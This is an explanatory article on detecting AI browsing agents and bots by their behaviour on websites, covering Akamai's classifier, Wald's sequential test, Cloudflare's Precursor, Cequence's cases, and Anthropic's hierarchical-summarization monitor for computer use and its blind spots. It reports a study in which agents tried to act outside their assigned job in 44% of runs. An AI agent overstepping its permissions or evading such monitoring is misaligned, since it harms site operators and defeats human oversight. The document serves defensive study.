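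A transformer starts by turning each event into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then updates each vector using the others, through a process called *attention*. For every event $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. The standard formula for the weight that event $i$ gives to event $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

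where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The new vector for event $i$ is the sum of all the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. A click can thus take account of a movement several events earlier, if training has shown that the combination is informative. Akamai found that this worked even for short sequences, which is important because agents produce so few mouse events.

Akamai's profile of one of its data scientists, *数据科学家 Michael Sparkman*, describes the model as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. This training needs no labels, so the model can learn what mouse activity generally looks like from ordinary traffic.

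The trained network reduces each sequence to a vector of 64 numbers. A much smaller neural network, with two hidden layers, then uses this vector to decide whether the sequence came from an agent. This second network does need labels. Akamai's *행동 원격 측정 데이터를 통해 에이전틱 자동화 식별*, the Korean edition of the first part, reports that the researchers got them by running Comet, Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension on customers' live websites and collecting 2,190 sequences. The human data came from the same sites, with about 85 human sessions for each agent session.

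This is more realistic than a test site with students, and the imbalance is closer to what a shop faces. At that ratio, if a detector caught 95% of agents and wrongly flagged 1% of people, almost half of those it flagged would be people. In training, Akamai gave more weight to mistakes on agents, the rare class, and created extra agent examples by adding noise, dropping some features and stretching or compressing time. The human labels may be less reliable than the agent ones, since some ordinary visitors to those sites could have been using agents.

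Akamai compared its classifier with three other methods, including *one-class* methods, which learn what one kind of visitor looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. Akamai's classifier, trained on examples of both kinds, did far better than all three. The researchers had reason to expect otherwise, because one-class methods usually cope better with unfamiliar data. But the classifier had examples of all three agents, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with a fourth. The Italian edition, *Identificazione dell'automazione agentica con la telemetria comportamentale*, describes the work as a proof of concept that Akamai intends to develop into a product.

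In these data, an agent's pointer typically appeared in one place, moved directly to another and clicked. Gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events were common. Akamai attributes them to the model's thinking, but the browser may account for part of each gap, given how long clicks took in *MyAG*'s measurements.

Most of the people the classifier mistook for agents had opened a page, clicked one link and left, so their visits were short and direct, like an agent's. Akamai expects better training to reduce these errors and proposes giving the classifier the average and standard deviation of the gaps between events, alongside the 64 numbers. That could well help with medium-length visits, especially as stretching and compressing time in training may have made the classifier insensitive to absolute speed. It will help least with the short visits that caused most of the errors, because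 a visit with only two mouse events has a single gap and so no meaningful standard deviation.

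## How weak evidence adds up over a session

Most events in a visit are almost as likely to come from a person as from an agent, so a detector can infer little from two mouse events. A longer visit helps because the small differences in likelihood add up. Probability theory gives a rule for how much each event should count and when a website has enough events to decide whether the visitor is an agent.

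### The weight of one click

Suppose a shop has found a trait that appears in 60% of agents' clicks and 30% of people's. The *likelihood ratio* of an event $x$ is its probability if the visitor is an agent, divided by its probability if the visitor is a person:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{agent})}{P(x \mid \text{human})}$$

A click with the trait has a ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2. A click without it has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so the trait's absence is evidence too.

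By Bayes' rule, an event multiplies the odds that the visitor is an agent by the event's likelihood ratio. If 2% of visitors are agents, the odds start at 1 to 49. A click with a trait that is twice as likely in an agent's click as in a human's doubles the odds to 2 to 49, a probability of about 4%.

If the clicks are independent once we know what kind of visitor made them, their ratios multiply. An agent that shows the trait in six of its first ten clicks has a combined ratio of about 6.8. If it keeps up that rate for forty clicks, the ratio is about 2,200.

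Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Lambda(x_i)$$

Each click with the trait adds 0.69 to the sum, and each click without it subtracts 0.56. On average, an agent's click adds 0.192 and a person's subtracts 0.184.

After one click, chance matters more than this difference, because the standard deviation of an agent's sum is 0.61, about three times its average. After 100 clicks, an agent's sum averages 19.2 with a standard deviation of 6.1, while a person's sum averages −18.4. A session can reveal an agent even when no single request or click does, because the average grows in proportion to the number of clicks, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

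### Deciding when to stop

A shop could fix the number of clicks in advance and look at the sum at the end. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain named Schuyler told the economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis during the Second World War that better procedures than such fixed-length tests must exist. The statistician Abraham Wald found one, the *sequential probability ratio test*, and set it out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

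The shop first chooses two error rates. One is α, the share of people it is willing to flag, and the other is β, the share of agents it is willing to miss. It then updates the sum after every click:

- If the sum reaches ln((1−β)/α), the shop decides that the visitor is an agent.
- If the sum falls to ln(β/(1−α)), it decides that the visitor is a person.
- Otherwise, it waits for another click.

If the test flags a session as an agent's when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper threshold B, every flagged sequence of clicks is at least B times as probable for an agent as for a person. Adding up these probabilities shows that the share of agents the test flags, 1−β, is at least B times the share of people it flags, α. B therefore can't exceed (1−β)/α, and Wald's test uses that limit as its upper threshold. The same reasoning, applied to the sequences that end in "person", gives the lower threshold.

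With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the thresholds are ln 950 = 6.86 and −2.99. Ten clicks in a row with the trait would be enough to flag a visitor, and six in a row without it would be enough to clear one. Most sessions are less tidy. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives a formula for the average number of observations, which divides the average final value of the sum by the average change per click. For an agent, this is

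$$\frac{0.95 \times 6.86 + 0.05 \times (-2.99)}{0.192} \approx 33 \text{ clicks}.$$

The same calculation gives about 16 clicks for a person. The test reaches a decision sooner for people because the shop tolerates more missed agents than false accusations, which puts the lower threshold closer to zero. A test with a fixed number of clicks would need about 60 for the same error rates, for people and agents alike. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

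Even 33 clicks is a lot for someone buying a kettle. A shop can reach a decision sooner by adding other evidence, such as typing and scrolling, to the same sum, or by finding a trait that better distinguishes agents from people. If 90% of agents' clicks and 5% of people's had some trait, three clicks in a row with that trait would push the sum past the upper threshold.

### When the two rates move closer

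The number of clicks needed to tell agents from people rises steeply as agents become more like people. Throughout the table, people show the trait in 30% of clicks, and the shop knows the agents' rate and sets its test accordingly.

| Agents' rate | Average clicks to decide on an agent | Average clicks to decide on a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 33 | 16 |
| 50% | 73 | 36 |
| 40% | 280 | 140 |
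| 35% | 1,100 | 530 |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of clicks the test needs. If the rates were 30% and 35%, it would need more clicks than almost any visit contains. If both were 30%, every click would have a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so observing more clicks would not help.

The outcome is worse if the agents' rate falls to 35% and the shop doesn't notice. Its test still assumes 60%, so each agent click subtracts 0.12 from the sum on average. By my calculation, the test would clear about 99% of these agents, after about 24 clicks on average. An ordinary software update can change agents in this way, without anyone trying to evade detection. Longer observation helps only while the two kinds of visitor behave differently and the shop has the right rates for both. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' scores stopped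 improving after a few minutes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clicks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the trait is a click with no pointer movement before it, and 30% of people's clicks have it because 30% of people use a touchscreen. Those people show the trait on every click, and the rest never do. Suppose also that 60% of agents always show it and 40% never do.

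Clicks after the first add no information, so the correct likelihood ratio is still 2 after ten clicks. The shop counts the ten clicks as separate evidence, gets a ratio of 1,024, and flags the visitor. It will flag every touchscreen user who clicks ten times, for a false positive rate of 30% instead of the 0.1% it chose.

The problem is how the shop calculated the ratio. Wald's limits on errors still hold for dependent events if the ratio uses the probability of the whole sequence, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics. But such probabilities are hard to estimate, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with their length. It is simpler to count each habit only once per session. The shop should also run the finished test on sessions it knows to be human and count the mistakes, rather than rely on α.

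To show in that check, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a shop would need about 3,000 independent human sessions with none wrongly flagged.

### Two agents in a hundred visitors

Even if the test achieves its chosen error rates, the value of a flag depends on how many visitors are agents. Take a million sessions, of which 20,000 (2%) are by agents, and a detector with 95% recall:

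| False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. A flag from the stricter detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001 = 950, which raises the odds that a visitor is an agent from 1 to 49 to about 19 to 1. If agents made up 0.2% of visitors, the same flag would be right about 66% of the time.

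A shop with few agents can compensate by raising its upper threshold, which with Wald's test requires surprisingly few extra clicks. Cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the average number of clicks needed for an agent from 33 to about 45. The threshold depends on the logarithm of α, so each tenfold reduction in false positives adds about 12 clicks. This holds only if the clicks are independent evidence.

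One of Choudhary and colleagues' two-feature detectors had 99.4% precision on test data where a third of the sessions came from agents. If its error rates stayed the same where agents made up 2% of visitors, precision would fall to about 87%.

### Early tests on server logs and port scans

Researchers were comparing single requests with longer visits well before browsing agents existed. In *Discovery of Web Robot Sessions based on their Navigational Patterns*, Tan and Kumar (2001) used a month of logs from the University of Minnesota's computer science department, divided into 180,602 sessions. They labelled the sessions mainly by the software's declared name and by whether the visitor requested robots.txt. They trained decision trees on features such as the types of file requested, the time between pages, and the width and depth of the visitor's path. Someone who follows one link after another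 makes a deep, narrow path, while a search engine's robot that opens every link on a page makes a wide, shallow one.

Tan and Kumar trained separate classifiers on the first page request, the first two, and so on up to seven. Accuracy jumped between one request and two, because the time between pages and the shape of a path both require at least two pages. Accuracy was close to 90% after four requests. Surprisingly, the robots' timing was more irregular than people's.

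The improvement applied to a minority of visits. About 70% of the sessions contained at most one page request, and only 13% contained four or more. The researchers also tested each classifier only on sessions that were long enough for it, so part of the rise in accuracy could come from testing on a different set of visitors.

The base-rate problem affected these results too. The 90% figure comes from tests with equal numbers of robots and other visitors. With ten other visitors to each robot, precision and recall were far worse. The accuracy figure didn't reflect this, because a classifier that never flagged anyone would have been right 91% of the time.

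In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) applied Wald's test, which Tan and Kumar did not use, to a different network security problem, detecting *port scans*. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find servers to break into. Most attempts fail because the attacker is guessing, whereas legitimate visitors usually know which server they want.

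The researchers assumed that a legitimate visitor's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. They aimed to catch at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of legitimate visitors, which sets the upper threshold at 99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test can flag a scanner at the fourth attempt.

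They ran the test on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and compared it with two intrusion-detection systems, Bro and Snort, which count how many addresses a visitor contacts:

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average addresses contacted before a flag | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Share of scanners caught | 96% | 15% | 13% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 96% | 100% | 62% |

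The speed is the more convincing result. The new test caught all 121 scanners that Bro had identified itself, and needed about a fifth as many attempts as Bro. The difference in the share caught is less reliable, because Jung and colleagues had labelled most of the other scanners by their high rate of failed connections, the same evidence that the test uses. They admit that this argument is "nearly circular".

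Short visits were also a problem for this test, which needs at least four attempts. The researchers therefore left out visitors who had contacted fewer than four addresses, about 91% of the total. Among the remaining legitimate visitors, the test wrongly flagged 1.2%, close to the 1% target, and left 15% undecided.

The assumed success rates can also go out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services come and go on many networks. A legitimate visitor's attempts will then fail more often, and a test that still assumes 80% success will give those failures too much weight.

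### Wald's test on a bookshop's visitors

Cabri, Rovetta and Masulli applied Wald's test to web sessions in *Online Web Bot Detection Using a Sequential Classification Approach* (2019). They had presented the method at a conference in 2018, and Suchacka, Cabri and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in *Efficient on-the-fly Web bot detection* (2021).

In the method's first stage, a neural network estimates the probability that each individual request came from a bot. It uses ten features, including file type, response size, the time since the previous request, and whether the request includes the address of the page the visitor came from. The second stage divides the bot probability by the human probability, adds the logarithm of the result to the session's running total, and stops when the total crosses a threshold.

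The researchers tested the method on 13,390 sessions from an online bookshop's logs for April 2014, a little under half of them by bots. It had classified 84% of the sessions by the second request and 99% by the sixth. It caught 93% of the bots, and 98% of the sessions it flagged were bots. Although it ignores the order of requests, it caught more bots than a rival method by Doran and Gokhale that takes account of how each request depends on the one before. The rival method caught 69% and left almost a quarter of sessions unclassified.

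Requests for the images on one page tend to come together, so counting each as separate evidence probably inflated the total. Suchacka and colleagues expected Wald's formulas to be unreliable here and chose their thresholds by trying many pairs on the data. The chosen pair, −5.4 and 4.6, was near the strict end of the range they tried. By their own conversion, thresholds that strict correspond to error rates of a few in 100,000, but the method flagged 1.3% of people and labelled 5% of bots human. Errors by the network or in the labels could also have contributed to this gap.

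A decision after two requests isn't directly comparable to the 33 clicks in the invented example, because opening one page produces several requests. Many bots in 2014 didn't request a page's images or style sheets, so the second request was often enough to identify them, but a browsing agent's browser does request these files.

The labels make this worse. The researchers labeled a session as human if the software identified itself as a known browser and nothing else pointed to a bot. Some of the signs of a bot, such as never requesting an image, were also closely related to the network's features. An agent using ordinary Chrome would therefore have been labeled human in the training data, and the network would have learned to classify such agents as human.

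Agents also made up an unusually large share of the sessions, which made the method's flags more likely to be correct. If agents made up 2% of sessions and the error rates stayed the same, about 59% of the flags would be correct, rather than 98%.

### Cutting a log into sessions

Before a shop can add up the evidence, it has to decide which requests belong together. A cookie makes this fairly simple, but server logs often don't include one. Suchacka and colleagues followed the common rule that requests belong to one session if they share an IP address and a User-Agent header and no gap between them exceeds 30 minutes. The 30-minute limit is a convention, and *Web Robot Detection* (2019) lists some earlier work that used 10 minutes and some that varied the limit between 30 and 60.

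If the rule splits one visit into several sessions, the sum goes back to zero at the start of each session. In the example with the 60% trait, an agent's sum after 33 clicks averages 6.3, close to the threshold. If the rule splits those clicks equally into three sessions, each sum averages only 2.1, and the test will usually reach no decision or the wrong one. A long pause or a change in the agent's IP address during a visit can cause such a split.

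The opposite mistake is to merge different visitors into one session. To track robots that spread their requests over several addresses, Tan and Kumar let a session include different machines from the same domain. This also merged separate people at their own university, who often followed the same links at about the same time, so Tan and Kumar exempted the university's domain from the rule. Jung and colleagues treated each IP address as one visitor. Of the 33 legitimate visitors their test flagged, 29 were web crawlers or proxies serving many people.

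Merging an agent's clicks with a person's can cancel the evidence. If the two click equally often, the person's average loss of 0.184 offsets almost all of the agent's average gain of 0.192. The sum then moves up and down at random until it crosses a threshold, and about a third of the time it crosses the upper one.

A cookie doesn't solve this in a mixed session, where a person hands over to an agent. Wald's test clears a person after 16 clicks on average and then stops, so it may finish before the agent starts. The shop could start a new sum at the checkout to exclude the person's earlier clicks, but few checkouts take 33 clicks.

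## Live scoring and patterns across many sessions

A shop can keep scoring until the visit ends to catch an agent that takes over at the checkout, but every new test is another chance to flag a person by mistake. If the shop restarts the sequential test whenever it clears someone, about every 16 clicks, a customer who clicks 160 times goes through about ten tests. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per test, that customer has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

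### How Precursor scores a visit

Precursor is a commercial system that scores visits continuously. Cloudflare began offering it on 13 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe how it works:

1. A customer's web pages pass through Cloudflare's network on their way to the visitor, and Cloudflare inserts a script into them. The site's developers don't have to change anything. Cloudflare assembles the script anew for each response and makes its code hard to read, presumably so that bot developers can't study one copy and work around it.
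2. The script listens for pointer movement, key presses, changes of visibility (whether the tab is in view) and changes of *focus* (which element on the page receives what the visitor types). It records the timing of key presses but not which keys the visitor pressed.
3. It holds the events in memory and sends them to Cloudflare at regular intervals, so Cloudflare can act while the visitor is still on the page.
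4. On Cloudflare's servers, several small programs called *evaluators* examine the events. Each one reads only the kinds of event it needs and raises a signal if something doesn't fit.
5. Cloudflare weighs the signals together and adjusts the session's bot score.

The evaluators compare different kinds of event because a bot that fakes one kind also has to make it agree with the others. One check is that typing happens only while a text field has focus. A person clicks a field or reaches it with the Tab key before typing, but a crude script may send key presses without selecting a field first. Another check is that the pointer moves only while the page is visible, since a person can't move the pointer over a hidden tab.

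Checks like these need exceptions, which Elmore and Wolters don't describe. For example, people press the space bar to scroll and use keyboard shortcuts when no text field has focus.

The checks also do little against an agent that produces hardly any events, such as Claude for Chrome, which usually fills in a field without pressing a key. Elmore and Wolters illustrate Precursor with a mouse-automation library that moves the pointer in straight lines at constant speed and keeps returning it to the same point. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study left no such paths, so Precursor would need other signals to catch them.

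The score persists when the visitor reloads the page or starts a new challenge, so a bot can't wipe its record by reloading. The session's state is in a cookie called cf_clearance, according to *Precursor*, Cloudflare's documentation for the product. Neither source covers what happens to the score if a visitor deletes that cookie.

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99, and low scores indicate automation. *Bot Management variables* includes an example rule that selects requests scoring below 30. The rule exempts bots that Cloudflare has verified, requests for static files such as images, and traffic from corporate proxies.

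Cloudflare warns that after turning on Precursor, sites that didn't use its older, one-time script check may have more traffic scoring below 30. A shop that already blocks everything under 30 could start blocking visitors it used to admit, even though its rule hasn't changed. It would be safer to log those visitors for a while before letting the rule act on them.

### What the published figures measure

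Elmore and Wolters write that scoring whole sessions improves precision, but they give no accuracy figures. A few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor had made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly one website), an average of about 2,800 per zone. These figures show that many sites use the product, but they don't measure how often it is right.

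Lee and Elmore also report that suspicious behaviour often starts in the middle of a session, and that control often passes from a person to an agent and back. They say the data confirm what Cloudflare had suspected, but the data are the detector's own output, which can't confirm that its labels are correct. A customer who browses with a mouse and then completes the checkout with autofill and the Enter key also changes behaviour mid-session, without any agent involved. Cloudflare could test the detector by having people hand over to agents at known times and checking whether the scores change at those times.

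### Choosing a response

A site can respond to a suspicious score by observing the visitor, setting a challenge, slowing the visitor down, asking for confirmation at payment, or blocking the visit.

Precursor's default mode comes closest to observation because it shows no challenge page and tries to verify the session in the background. As a result, it can't guarantee that every session gets verified. The stricter mode challenges any visitor without a valid session. A shop can run the default mode across its site and the strict mode only at checkout. Strict mode can shut out legitimate software that doesn't send the cookie, such as the servers behind a phone app.

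Precursor can also withdraw a visitor's clearance and set another challenge. This stops a bot from passing one check and then acting without restriction for the rest of the visit. However, OpenClaw passed every challenge in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, so another challenge may not stop a capable agent.

Responses to scores from early in a session should be mild, because those scores are based on little activity. Most of the people whom Akamai's classifier wrongly flagged had made very short visits.

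A site can slow visitors down by limiting their requests. Lee and Elmore announced a queue that would delay well-behaved bots, such as shopping agents, but still let them through. For unwelcome bots, they announced random responses, in which the site randomly blocks, challenges or allows each request. A developer whose bot always gets the same error can change one thing at a time until the error disappears. Random responses make such experiments less informative. They would also confuse customers wrongly flagged as bots, and the shop's support staff might be unable to reproduce the problem.

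Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads bots through endless generated pages, which can contain fake prices or stock levels. If a shop mistakenly showed these pages to a customer's shopping agent, the agent might give the customer a false price.

Asking for confirmation avoids part of the detection problem, because a shop can request approval of a payment without knowing whether a person or an agent filled the cart. Help Net Security's *Cequence introduces behavioral bot detection and biometric verification without CAPTCHAs* describes one such product from Cequence Security. When the detector flags a session, the customer scans a fingerprint or face, and the device returns signed proof that a person responded on a registered device. The site can let agents take low-risk actions freely and require this check only before irreversible ones, such as wire transfers.

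The check also gives an imperfect measure of false positives. Cequence argues that it makes them measurable because each customer who passes is a real person whom the detector flagged. But a user whose agent runs on their own laptop can touch the sensor when asked, so the detector may have been right that software was driving the session. The count also leaves out people who give up when they see the prompt.

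The right response depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a fraudulent order costs a shop $100. Blocking always prevents the loss, but the shop loses $20 for each honest customer it turns away. Confirmation stops 80% of fraud and costs an average of 50 cents per honest customer, because a few abandon their orders. If $p$ is the probability that an order is fraudulent, the expected gains in dollars over doing nothing are

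$$\text{confirm: } 80p - 0.5(1-p) \qquad \text{block: } 100p - 20(1-p).$$

Confirmation is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.6%, but blocking is better only above about 49%. Most suspicious orders would fall between these two thresholds.

The formula uses the probability of fraud, while a bot score estimates whether a visit is automated. Cequence found that 85% of agent visits in a sample of 281,627 from mid-October 2026 only read pages or compared products, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

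Visits in which agents act are becoming more common. Cequence found that the share of established agents' visits that involved signing in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Visits with an action grew by 240%, which alone would have raised the share only to about 5%. Much of the rise came from a 73% fall in visits that only read pages.

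### 414,210 failed visits to a sign-in page

Some abuse can't be seen in any one session because each visit looks ordinary. Cequence (2026) publicised several such cases in November 2026, when it announced *Agentic AI Runtime Security, Governance, and Control*, a report written with input from the consultancy KPMG in Singapore. The figures are Cequence's own and favour the behavioural detection it sells.

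In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name Google-Agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and failed. Cequence concluded that attackers were *credential stuffing*, which means trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and that Google was not involved. There were about three of these false visits for every two genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

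One failed sign-in means very little, since people often mistype their passwords, but a long run of failures is hard to explain that way. Even if half of all honest visits to the sign-in page failed, 20 independent failures in a row would happen only about once in a million times.

It is odd, though, that every attempt failed. Credential stuffing relies on some people reusing their passwords, so a few attempts usually work. Perhaps the marketplace was already refusing everything that arrived under this name. If so, a genuine agent would also have failed every time, and the failures would be weaker evidence than they appear. It would still be suspicious that the visitors opened no other page, because an agent shopping for a customer has to look at products.

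Web Bot Auth can't yet show which visits are genuine, because Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, another vendor, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September.

Bots that use a false name can also damage the reputation of the company they impersonate. Cequence found that bots identifying themselves as Perplexity's agents were searching for keys, configuration files and admin pages in 63% of their visits. Any bot can use that name, so Cequence cautioned that the figure doesn't implicate Perplexity.

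### Linking requests that look unrelated

A site needs a way to link visits before it can find patterns across them. In *The massive stealthy bot attacks hitting telecom APIs*, Mills describes an older case from Cequence's work in which attackers sent 22 million requests to a telecom company's trade-in service. They were looking for valid IMEIs, the numbers that identify individual phones, to submit fraudulent trade-ins. The requests came from home internet addresses in the company's main market during business hours, so neither the addresses nor the timing looked suspicious.

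A customer trading in a phone normally checks one number, but the attackers worked through numbers systematically. They also reused *access tokens*, codes that a server issues to a visitor who has signed in. The investigators could follow the bot from one part of the service to another by grouping requests by token. Counting the different phone numbers or IMEIs looked up with each token would be a simple way to catch similar attacks.

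The period over which a site counts failed logins also matters. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 internet addresses and tries one password an hour from each. No address exceeds a limit of five failures a minute, but together they make 24,000 attempts a day. A daily count would show 24 failures from every address. Cloudflare says its Adaptive Intelligence detection engine, announced in August 2026, examines several time frames at once to catch slow attacks like this. The engine also combines Precursor's data on individual sessions with traffic from across Cloudflare's network.

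### A browser update reveals a fleet

Cequence's 2026 telecom case involved agents that were apparently doing nothing wrong. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic appeared on a major carrier's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether phones qualified for trade-in and put devices in carts. They presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

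Then a new version of the browser came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but its share of this traffic rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours. People update their own computers at different times, while a company running a fleet of cloud browsers can update all of them at once.

The new version is weak evidence about any single visitor. If customers updated at a steady rate over the two weeks, about 14% would have had it after two days. Seeing it would then multiply the odds that a visitor belongs to the fleet by 0.98/0.14 = 7. If 2% of visitors came from the fleet, the probability would rise to only 12.5%. After two weeks, nearly everyone would have the new version, so it would no longer help identify the fleet. But when thousands of supposedly unrelated visitors update together, a common operator is by far the best explanation.

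To calculate the 98%, Cequence must already have separated this traffic from the rest, but Help Net Security doesn't say how. If the visits shared a network or a browser fingerprint, Cequence would have used the update to confirm an existing suspicion, not to find hidden agents. The method also wouldn't work for a local agent that uses the customer's own browser, because the agent and the customer would switch versions at the same time.

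Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the fleet's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. Blocking it would have turned away customers who had chosen to use an agent.

### Logins that bot detection scored as ordinary

Cequence's third case shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as abuse. Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of these, roughly 2.9 million, scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. A low score here means a request looks human, the opposite of Cloudflare's scale, where a low score suggests automation.

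Siefker (2026), a sales executive at Cequence, writes in *What the Rest of the Industry Isn’t Telling You* that the "unauthorised" attempts came from home-automation platforms, connectors for AI assistants and developers' own tools, and that they involved real users and valid credentials. An assistant might sign in to the brand's service because its user had asked it to do something at home. The activity Cequence calls an attack seems to have included many customers using their own accounts through software the brand hadn't approved.

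Siefker also says that the defence disrupted no legitimate customers. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, since people whose home automation stopped working probably considered themselves legitimate customers.

The 82% figure has a similar weakness. It is a share of the traffic that Cequence blocked, so it shows that two methods disagreed but not which one was right. A fair comparison would need an independent judgement of each login and a count of the legitimate logins that each method blocked.

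The case shows a limit of systems like Precursor. Much of the traffic went directly to the brand's *APIs*, the interfaces through which programs exchange data without loading a page, so there was no page in which to run a script. Cequence's Intent Graph instead uses the requests to model how real users move through a particular application, and looks for departures from that model. Some of the tools switched to automated browsers when the direct route stopped working, and Cequence says it blocked those too.

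### Summaries of summaries

An operator can compare an agent's actions with its instructions. In a study of Cequence's research prototype, agents with only logins and fixed permissions tried to act outside their assigned job in 44% of runs. When a separate control checked every action against a written description of the job, the rate fell to 1%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 76% to 95%. Cequence didn't include the number of runs in its announcement.

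Checking whether an agent's actions fit its job can't catch a harmful project made up of individually harmless jobs. The same request to click a button on a website may come from a user testing the site or from one running a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers by clicking on their advertisements in bulk.

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024. A conventional safety classifier gives each interaction a score for harm. If every click scores 0.02, the average over 10,000 clicks is still 0.02, and the scores don't show that all the clicks were on the same advertisement. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025:

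1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning the full input to Claude and its response. This can reduce hundreds of thousands of *tokens* (the small pieces of text or image that a model processes) to a few hundred. The summary states what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. The system collects the summaries, usually those from one user. Hundreds of them fit into a single input for the model.
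3. The model writes a second summary, which describes the user's different activities and any harm they might cause. It cites typical interactions as evidence.
4. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies. The level helps to determine which cases people should review.
5. A reviewer reads the second summary. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

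The random sample matters because the model chose the citations. If it described a user's activity incorrectly, it could still cite the few interactions that fit that description.

The instructions also tell the model to report obvious harm that isn't on its list. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. The worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues found outside known safety tests was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

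To check the first stage, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries rated "mostly" accurate or complete, which had minor faults. With 96% accurate enough, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 that weren't. Scattered mistakes like these wouldn't hide a click farm, but it could be missed if every summary left out the same detail.

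The second stage has weaker support. Sumers and colleagues call its summaries highly reliable in practice. They measured the precision and recall of its harm labels against reviewers' judgements but don't publish the results. Reviewers looked at the original interactions only if the second summary suggested a problem, which can expose false alarms but can't show how many harmful users the system missed. Anthropic could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of users whose summaries looked harmless, though its staff would have to read more innocent people's activity.

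The method could help with the resale problem, which a single shop can't solve alone. If a buyer has an agent buy one scarce kettle from each of 50 shops, each shop records a normal purchase, but a summary of the buyer's activity would show all 50. A buyer who splits the purchases among several accounts with the operator would be harder to catch, because the summaries normally cover one account at a time. Clio, another Anthropic system, groups similar activity from many users, so it might reveal a cluster of accounts buying the same kettle.

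## Where detection fails

Behavioural detectors rely on assumptions about how people use a website, mainly that they move a pointer, click and type at a human pace. Some customers do almost none of this. In some visits, a person and an agent share the work. An agent that a detector identifies this week may also behave differently next week.

### People who look automated

A *screen reader* is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Its users often jump between headings or buttons with the keyboard, then press a key to activate the one they want, so the page may record a click with no pointer movement before it. Voice control has a similar effect. When the user says "click add to cart", the software activates the button directly. Dictated text can arrive a phrase at a time.

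A *switch device* gives a person with limited movement one or two buttons. In a common setup, a highlight steps through the controls on the page at a fixed interval, and the person presses the switch when it reaches the one they want. This can make the gaps between actions unusually regular.

Many people use password managers or autofill, which complete several fields almost at once without a key press and so leave some of the same traces as AI browsing agents.

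Some agents resemble screen reader users because they read pages through the *accessibility tree*, a simplified version of the DOM that the browser builds for screen readers. The tree gives the type, name and state of each button, link and field. Meta's personal agent, Muse, reads pages this way, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*. Muse and a blind customer may both pick "Add to cart" from a list of named controls, wherever the button appears on the screen.

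Fullstory found out how common these traces are when its data scientist Logan Thomas sent Muse to buy fruit on a mock shopping site. One of the company's existing signals, which marks pages where the pointer doesn't move as expected, fired on seven of the eight pages Muse visited. Fullstory's *Muse is here. Can you see what it's doing on your site?* reports that the same signal fired on 1,017,795 other sessions that day. Some of those could have been other bots or unrecognised Muse visits. But the signal also fired on at least one page in 92% of a small set of human sessions, because people read without touching the mouse or scroll with the keyboard.

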